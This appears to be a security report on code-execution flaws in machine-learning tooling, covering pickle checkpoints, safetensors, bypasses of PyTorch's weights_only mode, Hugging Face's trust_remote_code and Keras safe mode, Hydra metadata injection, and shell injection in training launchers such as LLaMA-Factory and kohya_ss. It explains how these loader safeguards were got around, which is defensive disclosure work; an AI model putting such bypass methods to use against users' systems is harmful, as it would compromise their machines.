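*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) dates PyTorch's adoption of pickle as its official format to 2018 and says the decision effectively made pickle the industry standard. Sites such as the Hugging Face Hub then made it easy to publish files in the same format to anyone, so many of the people loading them no longer knew who had made them.

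A PyTorch checkpoint is now normally a zip archive, in which a file called `data.pkl` describes the structure. PyTorch usually stores the numbers separately, in a folder called `data`, and the pickle refers to them by an identifier. When PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, opens the archive, the pickle machine runs the opcodes in `data.pkl`. A checkpoint of several gigabytes can therefore be almost entirely inert numbers and still contain a short program that runs when the file is loaded.

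### How safetensors stores the same weights

Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for model weights, replaces the program in a pickle file with a table of contents. According to its documentation on docs.rs, a site for Rust packages, Hugging Face created the format mainly to remove the need for pickle in PyTorch.

According to Hugging Face's specification, the first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header comes next, as JSON text, and lists every tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers in the tensors.

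The specification's example is a 1 × 16 × 256 tensor of 16-bit numbers. It has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so its beginning and end must be 8,192 bytes apart. A loader can check this before reading any of the data, which is impossible with an object that is created only as a program runs.

The header may also hold free text under the key `__metadata__`. An attacker could write the name of a dangerous function there or use it as a tensor name, but the loader would treat it as text. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a 100 MB limit on the header that stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. A safetensors loader could still have bugs, but the format has no instruction that an attacker could misuse.

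Safetensors is less convenient than pickle for resuming a run. A training tool can store an optimizer's running averages as tensors and its settings as text, but it then needs code to rebuild the optimizer's state from them. Custom classes need still more code. A developer may therefore download her base model as safetensors but save her own checkpoints as pickle files, which the training job reloads after each failure.

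### CVE-2025-23298 in NVIDIA Merlin Transformers4Rec

Transformers4Rec is an NVIDIA library for training recommender systems, such as those that predict what a visitor to an online shop will want to see next. It is part of the Merlin collection of tools and adapts language-model designs from Hugging Face Transformers to sequences of user behaviour. The Zero Day Initiative's threat hunting team found a flaw in the library while examining how machine learning frameworks save and load models (Girnus, 2025, *CVE-2025-23298*).

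The flaw was in the function `load_model_trainer_states_from_checkpoint`, which restores a model's state when someone resumes training or deploys the model. The function passed the checkpoint to `torch.load` without any safety settings. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default, but in older versions pickle would call any functions named in the file.

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a checkpoint with a call to an operating-system command in the entry that should have held the model's weights. The command ran when the loader reached that entry, before loading any weights.

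Girnus describes the outcome as code execution with root privileges, which give full control of a Linux machine. This is true only if the process that loads the checkpoint is running as root. Zero Day Initiative's advisory on the flaw (2025) more carefully describes the code as running "in the context of the current process", with the same rights as that process. Girnus writes that such processes often have elevated privileges in production. He considers the flaw particularly dangerous in automated pipelines, which load models without anyone reviewing them.

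The team reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 22 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the CVE record 83 days later, on 13 August. The fix (commit b7eaea5) replaced the direct call with a custom loading function that rebuilds only objects of approved classes. The function should refuse to import anything else named in a file.

The description in NVIDIA's record, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23298* (2025), places the vulnerability "in a python dependency" and classifies it as code injection (CWE-94). Girnus, however, found it in the library's own function and attributes it to unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). An administrator who took the record literally might look for a different package to update. The record does list every version without commit b7eaea5 as affected, so users can look up the repaired code, which they couldn't do from Microsoft's record for DeepSpeed.

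The two accounts also differ on whether the victim has to act. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23298* (2025) shows the vector behind the score of 7.8, which assumes that the attacker has low privileges and needs no user interaction. According to Zero Day Initiative's advisory, the target must open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. The advisory fits the demonstration better, since the malicious code runs only when something loads the checkpoint. On a training cluster, though, an automatic restart can load it without any user action.

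The problem continued after NVIDIA's August 2025 fix. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-50110* (2025) covers CVE-2025-33213, a deserialization flaw in the library's Trainer component, which contains the repaired function. That flaw was published in December 2025. On 31 December, another researcher reported a flaw in the repaired function itself. Zero Day Initiative (2026) published that finding in August 2026 under the same title as its 2025 notice.

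The second notice doesn't identify the remaining flaw. The list of approved classes may have been too broad, or the function may have reached pickle another way. According to Python's manual, even a restricted loader is only as safe as what it allows. Meanwhile, a third researcher had found the same type of flaw in a different function, described in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Transformers4Rec Model.load Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). NVIDIA has issued updates for both.

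### NeMo and PyTorch Image Models

In February 2026 NVIDIA disclosed two similar flaws in NeMo, a larger and more general training tool. Both could allow code from a model to run, and both were fixed in version 2.6.1. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) traces one of them, CVE-2025-33236, which did not involve pickle, to the importers that bring models from the Hugging Face Hub into NeMo. Several of these importers had `trust_remote_code` permanently set to "true", the same mistake LLaMA-Factory's developers made.

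If a user imported a model whose repository contained malicious Python code, NeMo would run the code without a warning. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented this, because the code was in a separate file. Cherny suggests that an attacker could lure people with a misspelled name such as "meta-1lama", where the digit 1 replaces the first letter of "llama".

Cherny reported the flaw on 10 September 2025, and the bug bounty programme reproduced it two days later, but NVIDIA didn't accept it until 5 February. The public description is much vaguer than hers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) states that "malicious data created by an attacker could cause code injection", but doesn't mention importers or the option.

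The other February flaw was unsafe deserialization. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33252* (2026) gives that classification but not the loading function or the type of file. In another copy of the record, *CVE-2025-33252* (2026), the vector is again for an attacker who has low privileges and needs no action by a user. A NeMo user could learn that she needed version 2.6.1, but not which files to avoid before upgrading.

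About five weeks later, NVIDIA published two more deserialization flaws, both fixed in 2.6.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24157* (2026) places one of them in "checkpoint loading", while MITRE's *CVE-2026-24159* (2026) gives no location. In June, NVIDIA disclosed another. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24228* (2026) lists all versions up to 2.7.2 as affected, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24228* (2026) lists all versions before 2.7.3. A team that had installed every update on its release day was still exposed to this flaw until June. All the deserialization records for NeMo have the same vector.

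The user's role is clearer in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (ZDI-26-429, 2026). The target must open a malicious file or visit a malicious page, and the flaw is in how NeMo parses checkpoints. The notice appeared on 15 July 2026, 113 days after the two March records, and links to the same NVIDIA bulletin. It doesn't give a CVE ID, so it could describe either of the March flaws. Version 2.6.2 would be the fix in either case.

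The notice's mention of checkpoints is only weak evidence that it refers to CVE-2026-24157. Zero Day Initiative published another notice on the same day with an identical title and description that credited a different researcher. The notices contain almost no information that could be used to match them to CVE records.

Michael DePlante, who found the flaw in ZDI-26-429, reported a similar one on the same day, 5 February 2026, in PyTorch Image Models, a Hugging Face library of neural networks for tasks such as recognising what a photograph shows. Zero Day Initiative published the notice, *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), as ZDI-26-523 on 30 July. The flaw is again in how the library parses checkpoints, and an attack again requires the user to open a malicious file or page. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.0.26, and the notice links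 to the code changes.

Zero Day Initiative (2026) had used the same description in February for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training very large language models. Its standard wording gives the cause as a "lack of proper validation of user-supplied data". To fix the flaw, developers have to limit what the pickle loader can call or stop using pickle for these files. The wording suggests adding a check on the checkpoint's contents, but an unrestricted pickle loader can run malicious code before such a check takes place. Each tool, and sometimes each function within it, has its own loading code, so developers have to fix the flaw in many places, and each place can receive its own CVE ID.

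### An audit of the paths to pickle

CVE records cover only the loading functions that someone has examined and reported. Liu and colleagues searched systematically for loading functions that call pickle, directly or indirectly. They started with a catalogue of model file formats that the security company Protect AI keeps for its bug bounty programme, and listed the official loading functions of the frameworks that use those formats. They then traced each function's calls with CodeQL, which analyses source code without running it.

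Many tools call pickle only through another library. So when the researchers found that a function such as `torch.load` led to pickle, they treated that function as an endpoint too and searched again for code that called it. They read the code along each chain and built test files to confirm that an attacker could exploit it. They also manually reviewed the frameworks in which CodeQL had found nothing.

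Five frameworks had file-loading paths that ended in pickle deserialization. The study counted 22 distinct paths and grouped them into seven categories by how the file wraps the pickle data. The data can be bare, compressed, packed into an archive, or wrapped in several such layers.

| Framework | Paths | How a file reaches pickle |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy, for numerical arrays | 2 | Directly or from a zip archive |
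| Joblib, for saving Python objects | 7 | Directly or after one of six kinds of decompression |
| PyTorch | 8 | Directly or from archives, including those of its model server, TorchServe |
| TensorFlow/Keras | 2 | From a Keras archive that contains NumPy data |
| NeMo | 9 | From a NeMo archive that contains a PyTorch or Joblib file |

The numbers in the table add up to 28 because four of the 22 paths occur in more than one framework.

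NeMo has the most paths largely because it builds on other libraries. It unpacks its own archive and passes a file inside to `torch.load`. In one speech recognition component, a user-controlled setting can send a file to Joblib instead, so all six of Joblib's compression methods are also paths into NeMo.

The total is a count of paths, not of separate vulnerabilities. Six of Joblib's paths differ only in compression method, and a single change to its loader could close them all. Some paths work only if the calling program has turned off a restriction. NumPy, for example, has not loaded pickled objects by default since 2019.

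Even so, the audit shows that the common advice to avoid pickle files is hard to follow, because file names often don't identify them. A file ending in `.pt` may be a zip archive, an older tar archive or a bare pickle, and PyTorch will try to load any of them. Opening a `.nemo` or `.keras` file may also run a pickle, so avoiding files ending in `.pkl` isn't enough. Existing scanners for malicious models missed most of the paths that the audit found.

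## Loading safeguards and how they failed

A file's name often doesn't show whether opening it will run code, so developers have built safeguards into loading functions and file formats. They promise that these safeguards let users safely open files from untrusted sources. PyTorch, Hugging Face and Keras each rely on a particular loading setting, while Safetensors and similar formats store only data. Since the start of 2025, researchers have published ways to bypass all four safeguards.

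### PyTorch's weights_only mode

Python's ordinary pickle loader calls any function that a file names. In weights_only mode, PyTorch uses its own loader, which accepts only names on an allow-list. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the message accompanying the original change, lists basic types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and a few of PyTorch's own types for tensors and weights. According to comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the allow-list also includes the library's internal functions for rebuilding tensors. If a checkpoint names a function that runs operating-system commands, the loader should stop with an error before calling it.

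Users had to turn this mode on themselves until PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6. In *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned that plain weights would load as before but files containing whole model objects would fail. Checkpoints with NumPy arrays or other extra types would need additions to the allow-list.

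When a legitimate file fails to load, the error message suggests either adding the missing name to the list of allowed names or turning weights_only off. Adding the name is sensible only for someone who knows what the named function does. Turning weights_only off "will likely succeed" but may let the file run code. A developer with a deadline will be tempted to turn it off, and PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends doing so for old checkpoints that contain whole model objects.

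PyTorch's developers called the mode "secure to our knowledge" in the security policy for version 2.6.0, but warned that it had a much larger attack surface than safetensors. They wrote that nobody should ever load an untrusted checkpoint with the mode off.

Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, showed that the mode was unsafe in versions up to 2.5.1. His report, which OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reproduces, became CVE-2025-32434. The report doesn't explain the mechanism, and later accounts give two different explanations.

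*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) attributes the flaw to TorchScript, a format that packages a model with its own program so that it can run without Python. Zhou and Song found that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files even in weights_only mode. The allow-list for pickle did not restrict what the program inside could do. An automated summary of their talk, Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, describes a separate engine with more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which could write and read arbitrary files. An attacker who can write files can often run code too, for example by replacing a script that the victim will run later.

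The fix linked from the advisory concerns the older tar archives that `torch.load` can still open. Alexander Lent explained in a comment on Hanwate's *Bug 2361314* (2025), in the Fedora Linux bug tracker, that PyTorch had no safe way to load these archives but loaded them even with `weights_only` on. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) also describes an attack through a tar file. PyTorch no longer opens these older archives in `weights_only` mode.

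Both explanations may be right, because an attacker needs only one format that escapes the restriction. Anyone who repairs an old version by hand may therefore need to block both routes. Fedora's patch for version 2.5.1 adds the check for tar archives but doesn't touch TorchScript, so it may block only one. Lent proposed the patch on 25 December 2025, eight months after the flaw appeared in Fedora's tracker.

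Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, which got past the allow-list in a different way. PyTorch does its arithmetic in compiled code that works directly with the computer's memory, and a mistake in that code can let a program write outside the space set aside for its data. This often causes a crash, but an attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes make the program run code of their choice.

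OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two missing checks behind this flaw. The restricted loader allowed a pickle instruction meant for filling dictionaries to act on other kinds of objects. It also did not check that a tensor's declared size matched the amount of data in the file. An attacker could exploit either gap without naming a forbidden function, so the allow-list had nothing to reject. PyTorch's developers fixed both problems in version 2.10.0.

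The advisory lists the affected PyPI package as `pytorch`, with only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, but people install PyTorch from PyPI as `torch`. A scanner that relied on this entry alone would miss nearly all affected installations. Users can also remain exposed when a database has the right name, because software distributors update on their own schedules. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two stable Debian releases as vulnerable, including one that ships PyTorch 2.6.0.

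Cherny, who found the `trust_remote_code` flaw in NeMo, also found a size mismatch in `weights_only` mode. In her account, a file declares a large tensor but contains very little data, so PyTorch sets aside a small block of memory and then lets the program read and write far beyond it. She reported this on 23 December 2025, and PyTorch's security team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January, two days after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 described what appears to be the same problem. Cherny presents her finding as remote code execution, but her article covers only the memory overflow, not the further steps an attacker would need.

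By then PyTorch's developers had weakened their promise. On 27 October 2025 they added a list of limitations to the documentation, which now says that weights_only "narrows the surface" of code execution attacks. The setting does not prevent a file from crashing the program or exhausting its resources, and memory corruption "might still be possible". Even a file that loads cleanly can contain values that cause corruption later. For example, a sparse tensor stores only its non-zero values and their positions, and a false position can make the program access the wrong part of memory.

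The current manual page for PyTorch's `torch.load` describes a check on the positions in sparse tensors. It also warns users never to load data from an untrusted source, even though the `weights_only` safeguard is on by default. Users who followed that warning would have little need for `weights_only`.

### The trust_remote_code switch

Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code` option is meant only to ensure that a model's Python code doesn't run unless the user agrees. It doesn't make that code safe to run. The option is off by default, so a user who has never heard of it should get an error or a prompt when a model needs its own code.

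CVE-2026-5241 let a downloaded model override the user's choice about whether to run its code. The flaw was in the Transformers code for LightGlue, a network that matches points between two pictures. A LightGlue model contains a second model with its own settings. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded settings file and used it for the inner model. An attacker could set this value to "true" in the file, and the attacker's code would run even if the user had explicitly refused. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists version 5.2.0 as vulnerable. A fix has to take the value only from the user.

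Some models come with their own code for generating text. In CVE-2026-80047, the Transformers function that loads this code saved it to the user's disk before checking whether the user had agreed. Debian's *CVE-2026-80047* notes that Transformers still correctly blocked the code from running, but the file stayed on the disk after the user had declined. An attacker would need another way to run it later.

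This flaw is much less serious than the one in LightGlue, but its score of 7.8 in OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) is based on a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which would normally suggest code execution. A fix has to move the consent check ahead of the download.

The first version of CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), published on 1 September, listed Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. CERT/CC later revised the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. Someone who read the first version and moved to a release just above 5.8.1 would still have had the flaw, and might not have checked the notice again.

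Three more failures affected diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media from random noise. All three let a model repository run code without consent. Zaban and Shani (2026) published them in *FaceHugger* on 27 July, though an advisory for one had appeared in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports about seven million downloads of the library a month. Many of these probably come from automated systems that install it repeatedly, so the number of people at risk is much lower.

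According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the developers had put the consent check bypassed in CVE-2026-44513 in the function that downloads a model, not where the library loads the model's code, so anything that reached the loading step another way avoided the check. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes one such case. A user could take a model from one repository and its code from another, but the library looked for code only in the first repository's list of files, then loaded the code from the second.

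Action1's *CVE-2026-44513* describes the other two diffusers flaws. In CVE-2026-44827, an attacker could get code past the check by putting it in a file called `None.py`. The name suggests that the library converted an unset option, which Python represents as `None`, into text and looked for a file with that name. In CVE-2026-45804, the attacker changed the stored copy of the model's code after the check. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* has an entry that appears to match this flaw, labeled TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). In that case the model loaded and worked normally, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes all three flaws.

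### Keras safe mode

Keras is a library, often used with TensorFlow, for building neural networks out of ready-made layers. Its Lambda layer lets developers add their own Python functions, and Keras stores each function's compiled instructions in the saved model file. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* explains that, under CVE-2024-3660, an attacker could hide code in a Lambda layer and have it run when someone loads the model. The record applies to versions before 2.13, the version that introduced safe mode. With safe mode on, Keras should refuse to load a Lambda layer's code.

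A `.keras` file could also run code through its settings file, `config.json`, which names the classes and functions Keras needs to rebuild the model. CVE-2025-1550, published in March 2025, let an attacker name any Python function and its arguments there, and Keras called the function while loading the model. The attack needed no Lambda layer, so safe mode did not stop it. The fix in version 3.9.0 restricted what the settings file could name. Also in March 2025, JFrog (2025) described a safe mode bypass that its researchers and Peng Zhou had found independently.

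Safe mode could still be bypassed after the repair. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) describes another bypass, which worked in versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes a third, in which a model's settings could call the Keras function that turns safe mode off. Keras would then load a Lambda layer from the same file without any protection, even though the user had asked for safe mode and had no reason to think it was off.

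CVE-2026-1462 involved another type of layer, TFSMLayer, which wraps a model saved in one of TensorFlow's own formats. These formats can also contain operations chosen by an attacker. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reports that version 3.13.0 loaded this outside model even in safe mode. The attacker's code ran only when the victim used the model to make predictions, so a test that only loaded the file could have missed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1462* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so users have to upgrade or avoid untrusted models.

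A later release, 3.14.0, had a flaw in the check on Lambda layers itself. The safe mode setting can be on, off or unset. Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* explains that the check treated "unset" as if the user had chosen "off". Ordinary model loading turns safe mode on, but a program can also rebuild a single layer or copy a model without setting it. Corgea, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, says such calls are more common than they seem. A fix has to treat "unset" as "on".

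These flaws have different immediate causes, but all arise because Keras rebuilds a model from names in a file. Each layer type has its own code for this, and safe mode protects users only if all of that code enforces it.

### Metadata that names code

Safetensors avoids many of these problems, but a program also needs information about how many layers a model has and how they fit together. This usually comes as metadata in the same file or beside it. Even if the safetensors loader ignores the metadata, another part of the training tool may read it and act on it.

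Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in NeMo, in Uni2TS, which Salesforce uses for forecasting, and in FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and a Swiss university. All three libraries used the `instantiate` function from Hydra, a tool for managing complicated settings.

Hydra's `instantiate` function lets a settings file name the object for a program to create, so a researcher can change a layer's type by editing a line of text. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-EXDIR-101* explains that the file can name any callable Python object, and that Hydra will pass it whatever arguments the file supplies. The REDUCE opcode does essentially the same thing in pickle. An attacker can replace a layer's name with the name of a function that runs commands, while leaving the accompanying weights harmless.

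NVIDIA assigned CVE-2025-23304 to the flaw in NeMo and fixed it in version 2.3.2. According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, Palo Alto Networks notified all three developers in April 2025, and all had fixed their libraries by the end of July. The flaw in Salesforce's library received CVE-2026-22584, but TechRadar gives no CVE ID for the one in FlexTok, so a company that tracked only CVE records could have missed that flaw. The word "hacked" in TechRadar's headline is misleading, since CybersecAsia's *Metadata poisoning vulnerabilities exposed in popular AI python libraries* (2026) found no sign of real attacks as of late 2025.

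### Four ways a safeguard fails

These cases fall into four groups, which need different repairs.

| How the safeguard fails | Cases | What a lasting repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| A logic error in the safeguard | CVE-2026-5241, CVE-2026-80047, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2025-9906, CVE-2026-12481 | Correcting the check, its timing or the source of its settings |
| A code path that skips it | CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-44513, CVE-2025-1550, CVE-2026-1462 | Putting the check where every path must pass |
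| Memory corruption beneath it | CVE-2026-24747 | Checking sizes and types before compiled code uses them |
| A second channel beside it | CVE-2025-23304, CVE-2026-22584 | Restricting what the metadata can name |

A logic error is usually the easiest to repair, because developers know which function is wrong. Paths that skip the check are harder to eliminate, because developers can close the reported one and leave others open, as the series of Keras flaws suggests. Moving the check to where code loads helps, since even paths nobody has thought of must pass through it.

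An allow-list offers little protection against memory corruption, because an attack can be built entirely from permitted types. The safetensors format reduces this risk because its structure is much simpler to check. When an attack comes through a second channel, the safeguard may be working perfectly. For example, when Hydra ran a function named in the metadata, the user's machine was as exposed as if safetensors had failed, although nothing in safetensors needed repair.

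One attack can belong to more than one group. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes a demonstration at Black Hat Asia 2026 that combined a skipped path with memory corruption. A TorchScript file reached a memory flaw despite weights_only mode, and the researchers used it to run code on a working installation of OpenSearch, a search system.

Programs can also disable a working safeguard. NeMo and LLaMA-Factory did this by permanently setting `trust_remote_code` to "true", and software for serving finished models has had the same problem. Corgea's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* describes two files in vLLM that overrode a user's explicit refusal. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) covers the same problem in LMDeploy up to version 0.12.3, which had no patch when the record appeared.

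The text-analysis library Flair turned off weights_only in one of its loading functions (CVE-2026-3071), according to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025). PyTorch users can override such choices by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every call to `torch.load` use weights_only mode. Some legitimate checkpoints will then fail to load.

### Whether a failed safeguard is worse than none

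Zhou argues in his report on CVE-2025-32434 that a safeguard can do harm if it leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Developers knew that ordinary pickle loading was dangerous and turned to weights_only mode because the documentation called it safe. Someone who would have refused a stranger's checkpoint might have accepted it with the mode on.

Other tools still repeat the safety claim about `weights_only` that PyTorch's developers have since weakened. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security mistakes, warns developers about unsafe calls to `torch.load`. Bandit's *B614*, the manual page for that warning, still presents `weights_only` as a "safe" alternative and says it ensures that only tensors load, but the mode also allows several other types, and users can add more. The warning disappears once a developer follows this advice, even on a version of PyTorch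 where the mode has a known bypass.

Imperfect safeguards can still make an attack much harder. An attack on an unrestricted pickle loader takes very little skill. To exploit CVE-2026-24747, the attacker has to corrupt memory in a way that runs code on the victim's particular machine, and a failed attempt may only crash the program. Partial protection also helped with CVE-2026-80047, where the attacker could place a file on the disk but could not get Transformers to run it.

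Users can also hold developers to what they say about a safeguard. PyTorch's security policy does not treat the general danger of untrusted models as a vulnerability. If a malicious file runs code with weights_only off, PyTorch is working as documented, and that behavior is unlikely to change. But the developers had described weights_only as secure, so Zhou could report its failure as a vulnerability, which received a CVE ID and a fix.

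This benefit depends on the developers being willing to keep the promise. Documenting limitations takes less work than fixing every memory error, and PyTorch's security team closed Cherny's report without accepting it. Reports can also stall. HiddenLayer asked Keras's developers about a coordinated release in August 2025 and received permission for a CVE ID that month. By 25 September it had no answer about the release, so it published its findings on 17 October.

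Whether the safeguard leaves someone worse off depends on what they would have done without it. The developer at the insurance company needs a base model and would probably have downloaded one anyway. For her, weights_only blocks the simplest attacks and has few drawbacks, even if a skilled attacker can get past it. The argument that the safeguard creates false confidence is much stronger for a company that accepts model files from strangers through a website because it believes weights_only is secure. Without that belief, it might have accepted only safetensors, or loaded each file on an isolated machine with no credentials. A single bypass then gives an attacker access that the company would not otherwise have given.

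## Command and code injection through settings and file names

A training tool can run an attacker's code even if every model and checkpoint it loads is harmless, because many tools build commands out of their settings. In command injection, text that should be plain data becomes part of a command, usually a shell command. VulDB's *bmaltais kohya_ss up to 23.1.4 basic_caption_gui.py command injection* quotes the definition in CWE-77, which covers any product that builds a command from outside input without neutralising characters that could change the command's meaning. CWE-78 is the narrower category for operating system commands. In code injection (CWE-94), the text becomes program code instead, for example when a Python program evaluates a setting as a Python expression.

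Injection flaws are usually easier to fix than deserialization flaws. They occur when a tool passes text, such as a folder name, to a shell or to Python in a way that lets it run as code, and users don't need that behavior. Deserialization flaws have a different cause, because pickle files contain instructions by design.

### A folder called R&D

Suppose the developer at the insurance company starts her job from a web form, and the launcher behind the form works like this:

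```
folder = text from the "results folder" box
line = "train --output " + folder + " --epochs 3"
run_in_shell(line)
```

She keeps her results in a folder called `R&D`, so the shell receives this line:

```
train --output /data/R&D --epochs 3
```

A shell treats an ampersand as the end of one command and the start of another. Given the folder name `/data/R&D`, it starts the training job with the folder `/data/R` and without the number of epochs (passes through the data). It then looks for a program called `D`, finds none and reports an error. The user has accidentally made the shell attempt a second command by filling in a form, and an attacker would do the same with the name of a program that exists.

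The launcher can avoid this by keeping the values separate:

```
arguments = ["train", "--output", folder, "--epochs", "3"]
run_without_shell(arguments)
```

No shell reads these values, so `train` receives the whole folder name, ampersand included.

Commands that rely on the shell's features stop working when passed as a list, as DeepSpeed's developers found with their command for AMD chips. The receiving program may also treat a value that begins with a dash as an option. Passing a list also doesn't ensure that the person filling in the form should be able to write to that folder.

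Code injection needs a different fix because it may not involve a shell. A launcher might pass the contents of the form's learning rate box to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates text as an expression. This lets the developer type 1/1000 instead of 0.001, but `eval` also accepts expressions that call functions, including those that run operating system commands. A safer launcher converts the text to a number and stops with an error if it can't. For settings that hold lists or text, Python has `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts only plain values.

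### Why training tools are prone to injection

The command that starts a training job on several machines needs a network address, the number of processes, the path of a script and often dozens of settings. Developers usually work out this command in a terminal, and the quickest way to automate it is to copy the line into a program and insert the changing values into it. A single line is also easy to show to users. For example, the training interface kohya_ss logs each command just before running it.

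Settings files add a route to code injection when they name the classes a tool should create, as with Hydra's `instantiate` function.

Web interfaces let more people exploit these habits. Someone who runs a script at their own terminal can already type any command, so the script's author has little reason to distrust the values they enter. Values sent through a web page need more scrutiny because they can come from people who may not otherwise be able to run commands on the machine.

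Many of these pages use Gradio, a Python framework that turns a function into a web form with a few lines of code. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 4* describes how the security researcher Sylwia Budzynska tested such a form by bypassing the page and sending values straight to the server. A slider for numbers accepted text, and a dropdown list of three other animals accepted "turtle". Only the browser enforced these limits, so a developer who put a dropdown's value into a command was wrong to assume that it had to be one of a few harmless words.

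Gradio 5.0, released in October 2024, rejects values that are not among the listed options in dropdowns, radio buttons and checkbox groups. Text boxes, which usually supply the folder names, must still accept whatever the user types. Budzynska extended the analysis tool CodeQL to trace values from Gradio forms to dangerous functions, and found 11 vulnerabilities in open-source projects this way.

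### LLaMA-Factory and kohya_ss

The LLaMA-Factory flaw CVE-2024-52803 closely resembles the one in the launcher above. OSV's *LLama Factory Remote OS Command Injection Vulnerability* identifies the input as `output_dir`, the results folder from the web form. LLaMA-Factory put its value in a command string and passed that to Python's `Popen` with `shell=True`. An attacker needed network access to the form but no account. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-52803* (2024), confirms the `Popen` call and lists 0.9.1 as the fixed version.

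The advisory recommends an argument list, but its sample code makes the list by splitting a string at the spaces. This avoids running a shell, but a folder name containing a space would still be split into two arguments. Building the list from the separate values avoids the problem.

This flaw's description is more reliable than its labels. NVD's *CVE-2024-52803* (2024) shows that GitHub classified it as CWE-79, cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. NIST added the correct type, CWE-78, which covers operating system command injection. GitHub may have mistyped the number, but a search for command injection that used only GitHub's label would have missed the flaw.

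The severity score is also doubtful. It is 7.5 because the vector in OSV's copy lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. But someone who can run any command can also change and delete files, and counting those effects would raise the score to 9.8.

GitHub Security Lab found command injection flaws in four functions of kohya_ss version 22.6.1, a web interface for training the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each function built a command from form fields and passed it to `os.system`, which runs text as a shell command.

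| CVE ID | What the user was doing | A field that reached the shell |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-32022 | Adding captions to images | Image folder |
| CVE-2024-32026 | Generating captions with a model | Training data folder |
| CVE-2024-32025 | Sorting images into groups | Group size |
| CVE-2024-32027 | Preparing captions for fine-tuning | Name of the caption file |

The code put quotation marks around folder names, which handles spaces, but a value containing a quotation mark can end the quotation early. The function that generated captions converted the batch size to a whole number before adding it to the command, so that field was safe. The function that grouped images inserted the group size into the command unchanged.

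On Windows, all four functions passed the same line to `subprocess.run` without a shell, which stopped the researchers' demonstration. Only users of systems such as Linux and macOS were exposed. The safer call was already in the code, a line or two below the dangerous one.

GCVE's *CVE-2024-32022* (2024) describes an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by another user. The NVD scored its severity at 9.8, and GitHub scored it at 9.1 because GitHub assumed the attacker could not make the system unavailable. CISA noted that a demonstration was public and that attackers could automate the attack.

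The description of CVE-2024-32022 gives 23.1.5 as the fixed version, as do the records for the other three flaws, OSV's *CVE-2024-32025* (2024), OSV's *CVE-2024-32026* (2024) and OSV's *CVE-2024-32027* (2024). The product data differ from this. The NVD lists versions before 23.1.15 as vulnerable to CVE-2024-32022, which may be a typing error, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-32027* lists versions before 24.0.1. None of the records explains the difference, so a cautious user would install 24.0.1 or later.

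GitHub Security Lab also found two flaws in kohya_ss that involved no command, so an argument list would not have fixed them. Both let an attacker use a form field to choose the folder in which the tool changed files. With one, the attacker could write any text, but only in a folder that already held an image. With the other, in a find-and-replace function for captions, the attacker could change any file whose contents they knew, such as another program's configuration. Fixing these flaws requires restricting the folders that the form can reach.

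### NeMo's 2026 records

NVIDIA's records for NeMo contain much less detail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24155* (2026) describes "a code injection vulnerability" in versions before 2.7.3 but names no input, component or function. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24155* (2026) adds that the attacker needs local access and low privileges but no user interaction. VulDB reports only that the flaw affects "an unknown function".

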